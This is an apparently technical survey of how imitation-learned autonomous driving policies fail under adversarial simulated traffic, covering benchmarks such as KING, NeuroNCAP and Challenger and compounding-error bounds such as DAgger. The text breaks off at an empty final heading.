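# Characteristic failures that adversarial traffic exposes in imitation-learned driving policies

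## How driving policies are cloned and tested against adversarial traffic

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle that uses sensor data to decide where to go next. Engineers can write one as a set of rules or train a neural network to copy a driver, which is called imitation learning. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a 1988 network that mapped camera images directly to steering commands. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, call imitation the standard approach for end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path.

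Imitation-learned driving policies can score well in ordinary traffic and still crash when another road user does something rare in the recordings, such as cutting in a few metres ahead or stepping out from behind a parked van. Researchers stage these situations with adversarial traffic, which consists of road users whose motion is optimised or scripted by hand to bring them into conflict with the ego vehicle (the one driven by the policy under test). A handful of failures recur across quite different policies, and they are closely tied to how the policies learned to drive.

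### From recordings to steering

Behaviour cloning is the simplest and most common form of imitation learning. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning, in which a network is trained on pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that an expert took in it, so that it outputs the same action. The expert may be a human, but in simulation it is more often a rule-based program, because human driving is expensive to collect there. The program reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator, while the network that copies it has only cameras and perhaps lidar, a laser scanner.

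*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) describes an early set-up in which a network learned to imitate an automated expert. The expert drove for 80 hours in a simulated town, at a steady 35 km/h on straights and slower in turns. Each sample contained a camera image, a navigation command (continue, straight, left or right) and the expert's action. The network took the image, the command and the vehicle's current speed as input and predicted the steering angle directly.

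Many later policies instead predict waypoints, the positions the vehicle should reach over the next few seconds. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) attacked two policies that take in an observation and a goal location on the route and output four waypoints. Controllers then convert these into steering and throttle. UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners common in this literature, take in images from all around the vehicle, data on its own motion and a left, right or straight command, and plan up to three seconds ahead.

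Training consists of making one number small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with network weights $\theta$, $N$ is the number of samples, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. Codevilla and colleagues mostly used the squared difference, and Hanselmann and colleagues the absolute difference.

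Nothing in that formula refers to what happens afterwards. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, set the training objective beside the one that matters on the road. Slightly simplified, they are

$$\min_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\text{expert}}\,\|a_t-\pi(s_t)\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\,[\,r(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

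where $r$ is a reward for things like progress and keeping clear of collisions. Cloning has no reward. It also averages over situations that the expert got into, whereas on the road the policy's own actions help decide which situations come up.

The average error doesn't reflect where errors happen, so an error of 30 centimetres counts the same on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist. It also ignores the order of errors. Codevilla and colleagues point out that errors that alternate from side to side may only make the car wobble around the right path, while a steady bias in one direction ends in a crash, even though both can have the same average size.

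Expert drivers rarely crash. UniAD and VAD learned from nuScenes, a collection of recorded human driving. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroNCAP* that nuScenes contains normal driving without collisions. A network that copies this driving gets little or no evidence of what a good driver does two seconds before an otherwise certain impact.

The often-overlooked controller at the end of the chain can also distort results. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examines the default controller in Bench2Drive, the dominant closed-loop benchmark. This controller often discards the steering implied by the policy's waypoints and steers toward the next point on the route instead, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. With this substitution switched off, UniAD's driving score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while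 VAD's barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). A dummy policy that ignores its sensors, holds 5 m/s and steers toward the route point scored 48.57. The substitution can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle, because it tends to pick the shallower angle. A crash or narrow escape under the default controller may therefore be due to the controller rather than the policy.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the policy plans from recorded sensor data, and the tester compares the plan with what the recorded driver did but never executes it. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle carries out the plan, the world responds, and the policy must plan again from wherever the vehicle ends up.

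Open-loop testing is popular because it takes little compute and is repeatable, but distance from the recorded path poorly predicts how well a policy drives. Codevilla and colleagues found in 2018 that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for seven newer methods and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between open-loop error and closed-loop driving score (p = 0.43), which is indistinguishable from no relation with only seven methods. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

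Open-loop scores that check the plan for collisions and for leaving the road predict closed-loop driving better. NAVSIM, a benchmark that rolls out a four-second plan against replayed traffic, produces such a score. Wang and colleagues found that it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight methods, which is a small sample. The component that counts at-fault collisions, the most relevant one to adversarial testing, correlated at only 0.45, against 0.83 for progress along the route. This is probably because all eight methods already score about 98 or more out of 100 on collisions, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

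Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BridgeSim* that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results dropped sharply once the simulation ran longer than the policy's planning horizon. They attribute most of the gap between the two sets of results to the mismatch between the two objectives above. Camera images that looked different from the training images also reduced performance, but adaptation recovered much of the loss.

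### Covariate shift and shortcut learning

Covariate shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use, while the correct action in each situation stays the same. Other traffic can cause it by putting the vehicle in an unfamiliar situation. The policy can also cause it through compounding error, in which small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in their own baseline policy, which was trained only on vehicles that were on their route, where steering and speed always fit together. After leaving the route in a test, the policy steered strongly toward the next route point at a speed that no longer suited the steering. A competent driver would have known what to do, but the training data contained no example of it.

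Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. A well-known example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when the cow is on a beach. Testing on held-out data does not expose the problem, because the cows there stand on grass too. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports a similar shortcut in a driving planner of the same name. The planner is privileged, meaning that it receives the simulator's true object positions instead of camera or lidar data. It had learned a fixed response to traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site but left the warning sign, the planner did not react to the obstacle. When they moved the whole site to the opposite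 lane, it planned a detour anyway.

The two explanations overlap. A shortcut does no harm until the situation changes and the cue no longer matches the reason for the action, so a crash often involves both. They still call for different remedies. Demonstrations from the unfamiliar state should help against covariate shift, but a shortcut can persist through any amount of extra data in which the cue still works. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that scaling up large datasets does not remove the opportunities for shortcuts.

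### Optimised adversaries, scripted hazards and edited inputs

An optimised adversary starts out as an ordinary vehicle in a simulated scene. The tester runs the scene, checks how close the adversary came to the ego vehicle, and adjusts the adversary's steering and acceleration to try to bring it closer on the next run. The tester repeats this until the two collide or the computing budget runs out.

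Physical limits keep the adversarial traffic plausible. Attacks commonly use the kinematic bicycle model, in which a vehicle moves only in the direction it points and turns at the rate $v\tan\delta/L$, where $v$ is its speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles. The vehicle therefore cannot slide sideways or spin on the spot. Some attacks, including KING, also discard any run in which the adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary.

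The ego vehicle reacts during every run, so the resulting scenario is specific to the policy being tested. Optimised adversaries are therefore good for showing that a weakness exists, but they are poor evidence of how often it would matter because the search targets rare events. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own scenarios.

A scripted hazard, such as an oncoming car that drifts over the centre line, is the same for every policy. This allows a fair comparison, but a script can miss a particular policy's weaknesses. A policy can also avoid a crash by luck, by arriving a second earlier or later than the designer expected. Hanselmann and colleagues encountered this problem when they replayed adversaries on fixed paths against a policy that had crashed into all of them. Further training on ordinary traffic alone cut the collision rate to 57%, presumably in part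 because the policy now drove a little differently.

Editing the inputs is a more controlled test. The tester takes one moment, moves, adds or removes a single object, and compares the policy's plan before and after, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with the cones. Often nobody carries out the plan, so the test shows which objects the policy responds to but gives no crash rate. Controlled edits to camera images and lidar data are laborious, so Gerstenecker and colleagues used a planner that takes a list of objects as input. Perception errors therefore cannot explain the flaws they found, but a camera-based policy may not have the same flaws.

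Evidence about cloned policies comes from all three kinds of test, but collision rates from optimised attacks are not directly comparable with those from scripted scenarios.

### The test beds

CARLA is an open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced for training and validating driving systems. It remains the most widely used platform for closed-loop tests, in large part because researchers can use it to stage scenes that would be dangerous or extremely rare on a real road.

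Bench2Drive (Jia, 2024) runs on CARLA and has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 scripted scenarios. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle), and its success rate counts the routes completed without any infraction. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues cite driving scores for Hydra-NeXt of 65.89 with a penalty for slow driving and 73.86 with speed reported separately. The best policies now score very high. One trained by Nguyen and colleagues reached 95, and PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that many CARLA policies copy, scores 97.

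nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, some 5.5 hours of real driving in Boston and Singapore. Its planning test is open loop.

NeuroNCAP turns such recordings into a closed-loop simulation. A neural renderer produces camera images for the ego vehicle's current position, the policy makes a plan, a controller converts the plan into steering and acceleration, a vehicle model moves the car, and the cycle repeats. Ljungbergh and colleagues designed the hazards by hand on 14 nuScenes sequences: a stationary vehicle in the lane, an oncoming vehicle that has drifted across, or a vehicle crossing from the side. Each is timed to produce a collision after about four seconds if neither vehicle changes course. The other vehicle does not react to the ego vehicle, and the scenarios include no pedestrians because the renderer cannot handle bodies that change shape.

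### When a failure is characteristic

A single crash may be specific to one policy and one scene. A failure is characteristic if it recurs across policies and scenes and the scenario is solvable, meaning the ego vehicle has a feasible path that avoids the crash.

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found the same two behaviors in nearly all of the leading CARLA methods of the time. The policies returned to position by steering toward the next route point, and they slowed down because their waypoints were an average over several possible futures.

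Solvability is harder to establish. The usual check is to run a privileged rule-based planner on the scenario and see whether it avoids a crash. In NeuroNCAP, Ljungbergh and colleagues provide a cruder check with a rule that brakes whenever UniAD's perception reports an object close ahead. With this rule, the car hit the stationary vehicle in 9.6% of runs. When the car followed UniAD's plan without the usual correction step, it hit the vehicle in 87.8%. Most of those crashes were therefore avoidable using information the network already had.

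The privileged check is not quite conclusive, whether the planner fails or succeeds. PDM-Lite fails about 8% of Bench2Drive's routes, and a better driver might complete some of them. But a planner that succeeds may have used information that no camera could supply. Nguyen and colleagues found that the usual experts brake for road users hidden from the policy's sensors. If such an expert avoids a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, a policy that cannot see behind the van may still have been unable to avoid the crash.

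## What kinds of crash adversarial traffic produces

### Collisions under an optimised attack

Hanselmann and colleagues tested KING, their 2022 attack, on two policies trained to imitate a rule-based expert in ordinary CARLA traffic. AIM-BEV takes a bird's-eye-view grid that the simulator generates from its ground-truth data, with separate layers for the road, the lanes and the other vehicles. TransFuser uses a front camera and lidar.

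Before the attack, the researchers measured how often each policy crashed in difficult hand-crafted traffic. They picked 82 routes of 80 to 100 metres through intersections in one CARLA town, put a vehicle at every possible starting point, and had several vehicles enter the intersection from different directions at the same time. Each policy collided on about 17% of the routes, compared with about 4% for the expert.

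The attack took place on 80 routes in four other towns, with one, two or four adversaries near the ego vehicle. After each 20-second run, KING adjusted the adversaries' driving to make this quantity smaller:

$$\min_{i}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(s_t^{0},s_t^{i}\big)$$

Here $s_t^0$ is the ego vehicle's state at time step $t$, $s_t^i$ is the state of adversary $i$, $d$ is the gap between their outlines, and $T$ is the number of time steps. KING picks the adversary with the smallest average gap to the ego vehicle and tries to move it closer. Each adjustment treats the ego vehicle's driving commands as fixed, which saves computing time, but the policy responds to the changed traffic in the next run.

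With four adversaries, both policies collided in at least 80% of scenarios. In a separate comparison that allowed three minutes of computing per route, AIM-BEV's collision rate was 78.75% with four adversaries and 86.25% with one. More adversaries probably make the search harder because they get in each other's way. These crashes are not hard to find. Even a random search, which tries out changes to the adversaries' driving, produced a crash on 63% to 69% of routes with only about 120 to 140 tries per route.

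Not all of these crashes are the policy's fault. In around 20% of scenarios, the rule-based expert could not find a safe path either. It could avoid a crash in the rest, but it forecast the adversaries' motion using information that the policies lacked. For example, AIM-BEV's grid covers a single moment, so it shows other vehicles' positions but not their speeds.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), constructing an escape along with each attack. Their method first plans the attack against an ego vehicle that has not yet reacted. It then plans an escape that begins only once the attack is observable, and accepts the scenario only if both paths pass a formal check. Learned planners still failed more often on these scenarios than on the unedited scenes.

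Hanselmann and colleagues sorted the avoidable KING crashes into six clusters:

- cut-ins ahead of the ego vehicle, together with rear-end collisions that the ego vehicle causes
- head-on collisions
- collisions while merging
- side collisions with oncoming traffic
- T-bone collisions at intersections in which the ego vehicle strikes the adversary
- T-bone collisions at intersections in which the adversary strikes the ego vehicle

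The k-means algorithm sorted the crashes into six groups. The number six has no special meaning, because k-means produces as many groups as the researcher asks for. The crashes were spread fairly evenly across the groups, although cut-ins, rear-end collisions and head-on collisions were the most frequent for both policies.

A competent driver would easily handle many of these situations. AIM-BEV drove into intersections without yielding to vehicles that behaved differently from those in its training data, and did not brake for a car that had stopped between two lanes. TransFuser did not slow down in time for a car that stopped inside an intersection.

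### Whether the policy detected the other vehicle

AIM-BEV received the true positions of the vehicles around it, so missed detections cannot explain its crashes, although they might explain those of a camera-based policy.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD on NeuroNCAP's scripted hazards. When the car followed the models' raw plans, it crashed in 98.4% (UniAD) and 99.6% (VAD) of runs with an oncoming vehicle (the frontal scenario), and in about 80% of runs with a crossing vehicle (the side scenario). Yet UniAD detected the other vehicle 83% to 97% of the time, depending on the scenario, when it was 5 to 15 metres away. These detection rates are averages over all runs, so they don't show whether UniAD had detected the vehicle in the runs that ended in a crash.

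Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, matched detections to outcomes run by run. They tested DiffusionDrive, a newer planner that starts from a few typical paths with added noise and refines them into a plan. They counted the other vehicle as detected if DiffusionDrive's own detections had a recall of at least 0.5 while it was 5 to 35 metres away, meaning that they included the vehicle at least half the time. Each run then falls into one of four groups:

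| Scenario | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Frontal | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

Crashes ended 29.0% of runs: 27.8% with the vehicle detected and 1.2% with it missed. Seyam and colleagues classify crashes with the vehicle detected as planning failures, which made up 95.9% of all crashes (27.8/29.0). For SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, the share was 95.8%. This share depends only modestly on the definition of "detected". Raising the required recall from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered DiffusionDrive's share from 97.8% to 89.3%.

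The overall row gives every run equal weight, and the other figures imply that about half of the runs had a stationary vehicle. NeuroNCAP's official collision rate weights the three scenario types equally and is higher, at 37.5%.

DiffusionDrive rarely hit the stationary vehicle, though such crashes were a serious problem for UniAD two years earlier. It crashed most often in the frontal scenario, in 57.0% of runs, and all of the crashes with an undetected vehicle occurred there. This is also the only one of the three scenarios in which braking alone cannot prevent the collision, so the ego vehicle has to steer out of the way.

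Seyam and colleagues built fast stand-ins for the planners DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive from copies of their planning components, then used an optimised search to find attacks against the stand-ins. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on threats, while those on SparseDrive also included many head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front. When the researchers rendered 50 attacks per planner as video, DiffusionDrive collided with the attacker in 26 and SparseDrive in 32.

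Seyam and colleagues interpret the concentration on cut-ins as a weakness of DiffusionDrive, and it may well be one. But the planner had a 57.0% crash rate in the frontal scenario, so the scarcity of head-on attacks cannot mean that it handles them well. The search kept only the attack that came closest to the ego vehicle in each scene, so its counts partly reflect which attacks are easy to find on the available roads. The same caution applies to the frequencies of the KING clusters.

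### What detection does not prove

DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of crashes, barely more than the 93.1% across all runs. This rules out missed detections as the main cause of the crashes, but it gives little indication of what the main cause was, so it is not strong evidence against the planner.

Detection gives another vehicle's current position, but a planner also needs to know where that vehicle will be in two or three seconds. Detecting a car in the next lane but wrongly expecting it to stay there would count as a planning failure under this definition. Ljungbergh and colleagues measured the accuracy of such forecasts for UniAD and VAD. With the other vehicle 5 to 15 metres away, UniAD's three-second forecasts were correct 94% of the time for stationary vehicles but 72% for vehicles crossing from the side. VAD's forecasts for crossing vehicles were correct 56% of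 the time. A forecast counted as correct if it was within two metres of the vehicle's centre, which is a lenient standard because two metres can separate a near miss from a crash.

A detection also does not prove that the planner used it. End-to-end planners usually produce detections and the driving plan in separate branches of the network, which share internal features, but nothing forces the plan to agree with the detections. In the stationary scenario, the simple braking rule described earlier showed that UniAD's detections contained enough information to avoid most crashes. The same rule failed in every frontal and side run, so it cannot show whether the detections were sufficient in those scenarios.

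A better test is to replace only the planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) ran this test on UniAD in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator that inserts cars into reconstructions of real drives. Look wrote sixteen conventional planners and gave them UniAD's detections, forecasts and road predictions, but no map or true object positions. The best planner searches for a drivable path around static obstacles and then optimises steering and speed along it, checking the plan against the forecast position of each moving vehicle.

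UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of these, the conventional planner finished the route using the same perception, so a better plan was clearly possible. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could be the cause. In the remaining 20, the conventional planner hit no car but did not finish the route. Only the first 31 crashes, or 17%, are demonstrably due to the planner. This figure is not directly comparable with DiffusionDrive's 95.9%, because the policies and simulators differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the stricter standard of proof used here.

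The conventional planner's slower start doesn't explain its overall advantage, though it may have avoided some crashes just by arriving later. Its driving score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 14.6 points higher than that of UniAD's planner in scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds, but only 4.0 points higher where the conventional planner was much slower.

Replacing UniAD's planner with a conventional one helped most with stationary and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the conventional planner hit it in 13. The replacement did not help against cars that steered at the ego vehicle, where the average score was 13.9 with UniAD's planner and 12.9 with the conventional one. Look attributes this to UniAD's forecasts, which do not anticipate that such a car will turn towards the ego vehicle. An adversary's motion tends to be unusual and therefore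 hard to forecast, so a crash with a detected adversary may be as much a forecasting failure as a planning failure.

### Cut-ins, tailgating and blocking in rendered video

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of manoeuvres on camera-based planners. Its system picks a background vehicle in a nuScenes recording and gives it a new path. A generative model trained on real driving generates candidate paths, and a vehicle model makes them physically feasible. A scoring rule then favours paths that pass close to the ego vehicle without leaving the road or hitting anything. The system varies the best candidates and repeats the process over several rounds. A video generator then produces footage for six cameras. The resulting 156 scenes include cut-ins, tailgating, lane blocking and cars pulling out abruptly from a parking area.

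The adversary optimises its path against the recorded ego vehicle, not against the policy under test, so all four planners faced the same scenes. Xu and colleagues report the share of plans that collide with something, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds:

| Planner | Original recordings | Re-rendered recordings | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
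| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The re-rendered recordings, which show the original traffic in generated video, serve as a control. The planners did only slightly worse on them than on the real footage. Collision rates in the adversarial scenes were about 7 times the control rate for SparseDrive and 19 times for VAD, with the other two planners in between. The altered traffic is therefore the main cause of the increase, although the video generator may also draw unusual manoeuvres less convincingly than ordinary ones.

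The rates look low because they are per plan, and each scene has about 39 plans. Per-scene rates are much higher. Xu and colleagues selected scenes in which one planner produced at least one colliding plan, and found that each of the other planners also did so in 45% to 85% of them. Several planners therefore appear to share some weaknesses. But the researchers give no comparable rate for unselected scenes, so part of the overlap may be due to scenes that are hard for any planner.

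Xu and colleagues manually reviewed failures by UniAD and SparseDrive and found two patterns. In some cases the planner wrongly predicted what the adversary would do. UniAD, for example, predicted that a vehicle on its right would turn right when it was actually overtaking, perhaps because vehicles in that position usually turn right in the training data. In other cases the forecast was reasonable but the plan contradicted it. SparseDrive planned a left turn while forecasting that another car would overtake on the left. Xu and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred, but the second is direct evidence that a planner can forecast correctly and still fail to act on the forecast.

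Challenger is an open-loop test, so it counts a plan that collides even if the policy might have corrected it half a second later. Errors also cannot build up over time as they would on the road. Seyam and colleagues found a clear mismatch with closed-loop results. One set of additional training data cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate on Challenger from 1.67% to 0.63% but did not improve its rate on the closed-loop NeuroNCAP, where it went from 37.5% to 38.8%.

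Challenger keeps its scenes solvable by discarding any in which the recorded human path would no longer be safe. A policy that ignored the adversary and drove exactly as the human had would therefore never collide. The scenes reveal policies that plan a path into a hazard, but they never require an emergency manoeuvre.

### A closed-loop test with adversaries

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-loop test platform. The platform takes traffic from real recordings, generates camera images for the ego vehicle's current position, and carries out the plans that the policy makes from those images. Each test has two runs. In the first, the other vehicles follow the recording while the policy drives, and the platform stores the ego vehicle's path. For the second, a forecasting model proposes 32 paths for one nearby vehicle, and the platform picks the one that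 best combines plausibility, smoothness and an early collision with the stored ego path.

The adversaries cut in, braked suddenly ahead of the ego vehicle, merged rapidly or contested the right of way at intersections. UniAD completed 86.7% of scenes without an adversary and 39.8% with one, while VAD completed 80.6% and 40.8%. Some collisions that the platform had predicted presumably did not happen, because the policy could react in the second run while the adversary kept to its chosen path. Geng and colleagues do not report checking whether the collisions that did happen were avoidable.

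UniAD also detected objects less accurately in generated images, with a mean average precision of 18.5, compared with 37.9 on real nuScenes images. Geng and colleagues argue that the adversaries caused the failures, rather than the image quality, because the images look realistic. Both conditions used generated images, so the adversaries do account for the drop in completed scenes. But a policy with such weak detection may have crashed into vehicles it had not detected, so the platform's results, unlike NeuroNCAP's, cannot be used to separate planning failures from perception failures.

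Adding an adversary lowered the two policies' average score for avoiding collisions from about 0.87 to 0.56, while their scores for keeping to the drivable area rose very slightly. In ordinary traffic, leaving the drivable area can be the main failure. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) examined 12,146 plans from a version of DiffusionDrive on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM. Of these, 653 scored zero, and 448 of those left the drivable area. Collisions might have been expected to dominate, since this version of the planner does not forecast the motion of other vehicles.

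### Failures that a collision search misses

Adversarial tests find mostly collisions partly because they are designed to find them. KING's search succeeds only when an adversary and the ego vehicle collide. If an adversary forces the ego vehicle to stop and then drives away, but the ego vehicle never moves again, the run counts as a failed attack in KING. It gets full marks in NeuroNCAP, where the score depends only on whether there was a collision and how fast the impact was. Neither test detects inertia, the tendency of a cloned policy to stay stationary once it has stopped, and a policy could even improve its results by getting stuck. A test also needs to measure progress along the route, as Geng and colleagues do.

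KING's objective also has no term for the ego vehicle leaving the road, although it penalises adversaries for doing so. Forcing the ego vehicle onto the pavement without touching it therefore does not improve an adversary's score.

KING, Challenger and the platform by Geng and colleagues all use vehicles as adversaries, HUGSIM inserts only cars, and NeuroNCAP has no pedestrians. Their crash rates therefore don't measure how the same policies would react to a person stepping into the road.

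## Failure to recover from states missing from the demonstrations

An expert who keeps to the lane and brakes early is almost never half off the road or one second from a crash. A policy that reaches such a state has to extrapolate, and a bad action can take it even further from its training data.

### How small errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how severe this failure can be. Suppose a drive consists of $T$ decisions, each of which can add a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate on the expert's own states, averaged over the drive, where an error is any action that differs from the expert's.

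The chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once is then at most $T\varepsilon$, the sum of the chances at the individual decisions. If it never departs, the drive costs the same as the expert's. If it does, it may enter states that the expert never visited. Its error rate there could be anything, so in the worst case every decision costs 1 and the whole drive costs $T$. Multiplying the chance of a departure by its worst cost gives

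$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T\varepsilon\cdot T\;=\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a drive by the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of a drive by the expert.

At an error rate of $\varepsilon=0.001$, a policy that makes $T=200$ decisions (ten seconds of driving at 20 decisions per second) has at most a 20% chance of departing from the expert. A departure adds at most 200 to the total penalty, so the expected increase is at most 40. If each error added 1 and had no further consequences, the expected increase would be only 0.2.

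The figure of 40 is a worst case that occurs only if all of the errors fall on the first decision and the policy never recovers. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive and the policy still never recovers, the expected cost is about 19. Real policies correct many of their small errors, which lowers the expected cost further.

The bound soon becomes useless for longer drives. One minute at 20 decisions per second is 1,200 decisions, for which $T^2\varepsilon$ is 1,440, more than the maximum total cost of the drive. Yet *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small network that learned from about 3.3 hours of demonstrations and then drove for hours without a collision. Its car was alone on the road and received lane-centre positions from the simulator's map, so this is a very easy case, but it shows that errors do not necessarily compound.

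### Letting the expert label the policy's own states

The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). A policy first learns from the expert's drives as usual. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labeled states are added to the training data, a new policy learns from all of it, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never reach.

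If the resulting policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the states that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back to normal driving within a few decisions, $u$ stays small however long the drive is. With $u=1$, the example above gives an extra cost of at most 0.2, compared with 40 for plain cloning. The comparison is a little generous to DAgger, because an error rate of 0.001 is probably harder to achieve on the policy's own states than on the expert's.

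When the expert cannot repair the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 40. This matters in adversarial traffic because the car may not have time to recover. While a car that has drifted 30 centimetres on an empty road has plenty of time to return, one that has failed to brake for a vehicle cutting in one second ahead may have no safe action left, in which case even a perfect label is of little use.

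DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training. A rule-based program in a simulator can label millions of states, but humans find the job difficult because the car does not respond to the actions they suggest.

### When cloning alone is enough

The quadratic growth in $T$ comes partly from counting errors per decision rather than per drive. If $p is the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive, the extra cost is at most $pT$, or $p$ if the only cost is 1 for a drive that ends in a crash. The bound $pT$ becomes quadratic in $T$ only when $p$ is replaced by its upper bound, $T\varepsilon$, which can be far too high.

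Suppose the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and, after training, reproduces all of $n$ complete recorded drives. Standard learning theory then implies that $p$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however long the drives are. Longer drives offer more chances to go wrong but also contain more examples to learn from. On this view, a drive's length alone does not make cloning fail.

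The argument depends on two conditions, and both are doubtful here. First, the network must be able to reproduce the expert's behavior, but a camera-based policy cannot do this if the expert brakes for road users hidden from the camera. Second, new drives must come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, but adversarial traffic is meant to change that mix.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides imitation problems into three regimes along similar lines. It uses a ratio $C$, the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than the expert did.

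| Regime | Can the network reproduce the expert? | Did the expert visit the states that the policy reaches? | Worst-case extra cost of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Near zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | The smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | No | No | $T^2\varepsilon$ |

In the running example with $u=1$, a ratio of $C=10$ limits the extra cost to 2. Once $C$ reaches 200, the limit is back at 40, and the expert's rare visits no longer lower it.

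Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real applications are in the Goldilocks regime. For these, they propose using a simulator to find the demonstrations that resemble the policy's own states and giving them more weight, which requires no new labels. In the hard regime, they think further help from the expert is unavoidable. They also attribute much of what others call causal confusion to covariate shift.

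### Two sources of unfamiliar states

In all of these results, other road users follow the same rules as in the recordings. The policy therefore reaches unfamiliar states only through its own errors, and a perfect copy of the expert would never reach them.

An adversary changes the traffic. Even a policy that makes no errors in the recorded situations could crash the first time a car cuts in two metres ahead, if no recording contained such a cut-in. The classic bound does not cover this crash because its $\varepsilon$ is an average over the expert's states in ordinary traffic.

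A similar ratio shows what can be carried over. Let $p(s)$ be the frequency of state $s$ in the training data, $q(s)$ its frequency in adversarial traffic, and $e(s)$ the policy's error rate in that state. If no state is more than $C$ times as frequent in adversarial traffic as in training, then

$$\sum_s q(s)\,e(s)\;\le\;C\sum_s p(s)\,e(s)\;=\;C\varepsilon$$

This bound is weak for rare events. Suppose close cut-ins make up 0.01% of training frames and 10% of frames in an adversarial test. The ratio $C$ is then at least 1,000, so with $\varepsilon=0.001$ the bound on the error rate is at least 1, which rules out no error rate. The policy could mishandle every close cut-in and add only 0.0001 to its average error in training.

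For a state absent from training, $p(s)$ is zero, so no finite $C$ exists and there is no bound. The policy may still handle that state, because networks often generalise to situations they never encountered in training, but a low training error does not guarantee that it will.

Running DAgger in ordinary traffic adds demonstrations from states that the policy's own errors produce. It adds few from states that other drivers cause, such as a head-on approach or an aggressive cut-in, unless somebody stages them during data collection. The policy's errors and other drivers' actions can also contribute to the same crash, for example when a policy that has drifted towards the centre line meets an oncoming car that has done the same.

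### Drift in unchanged traffic

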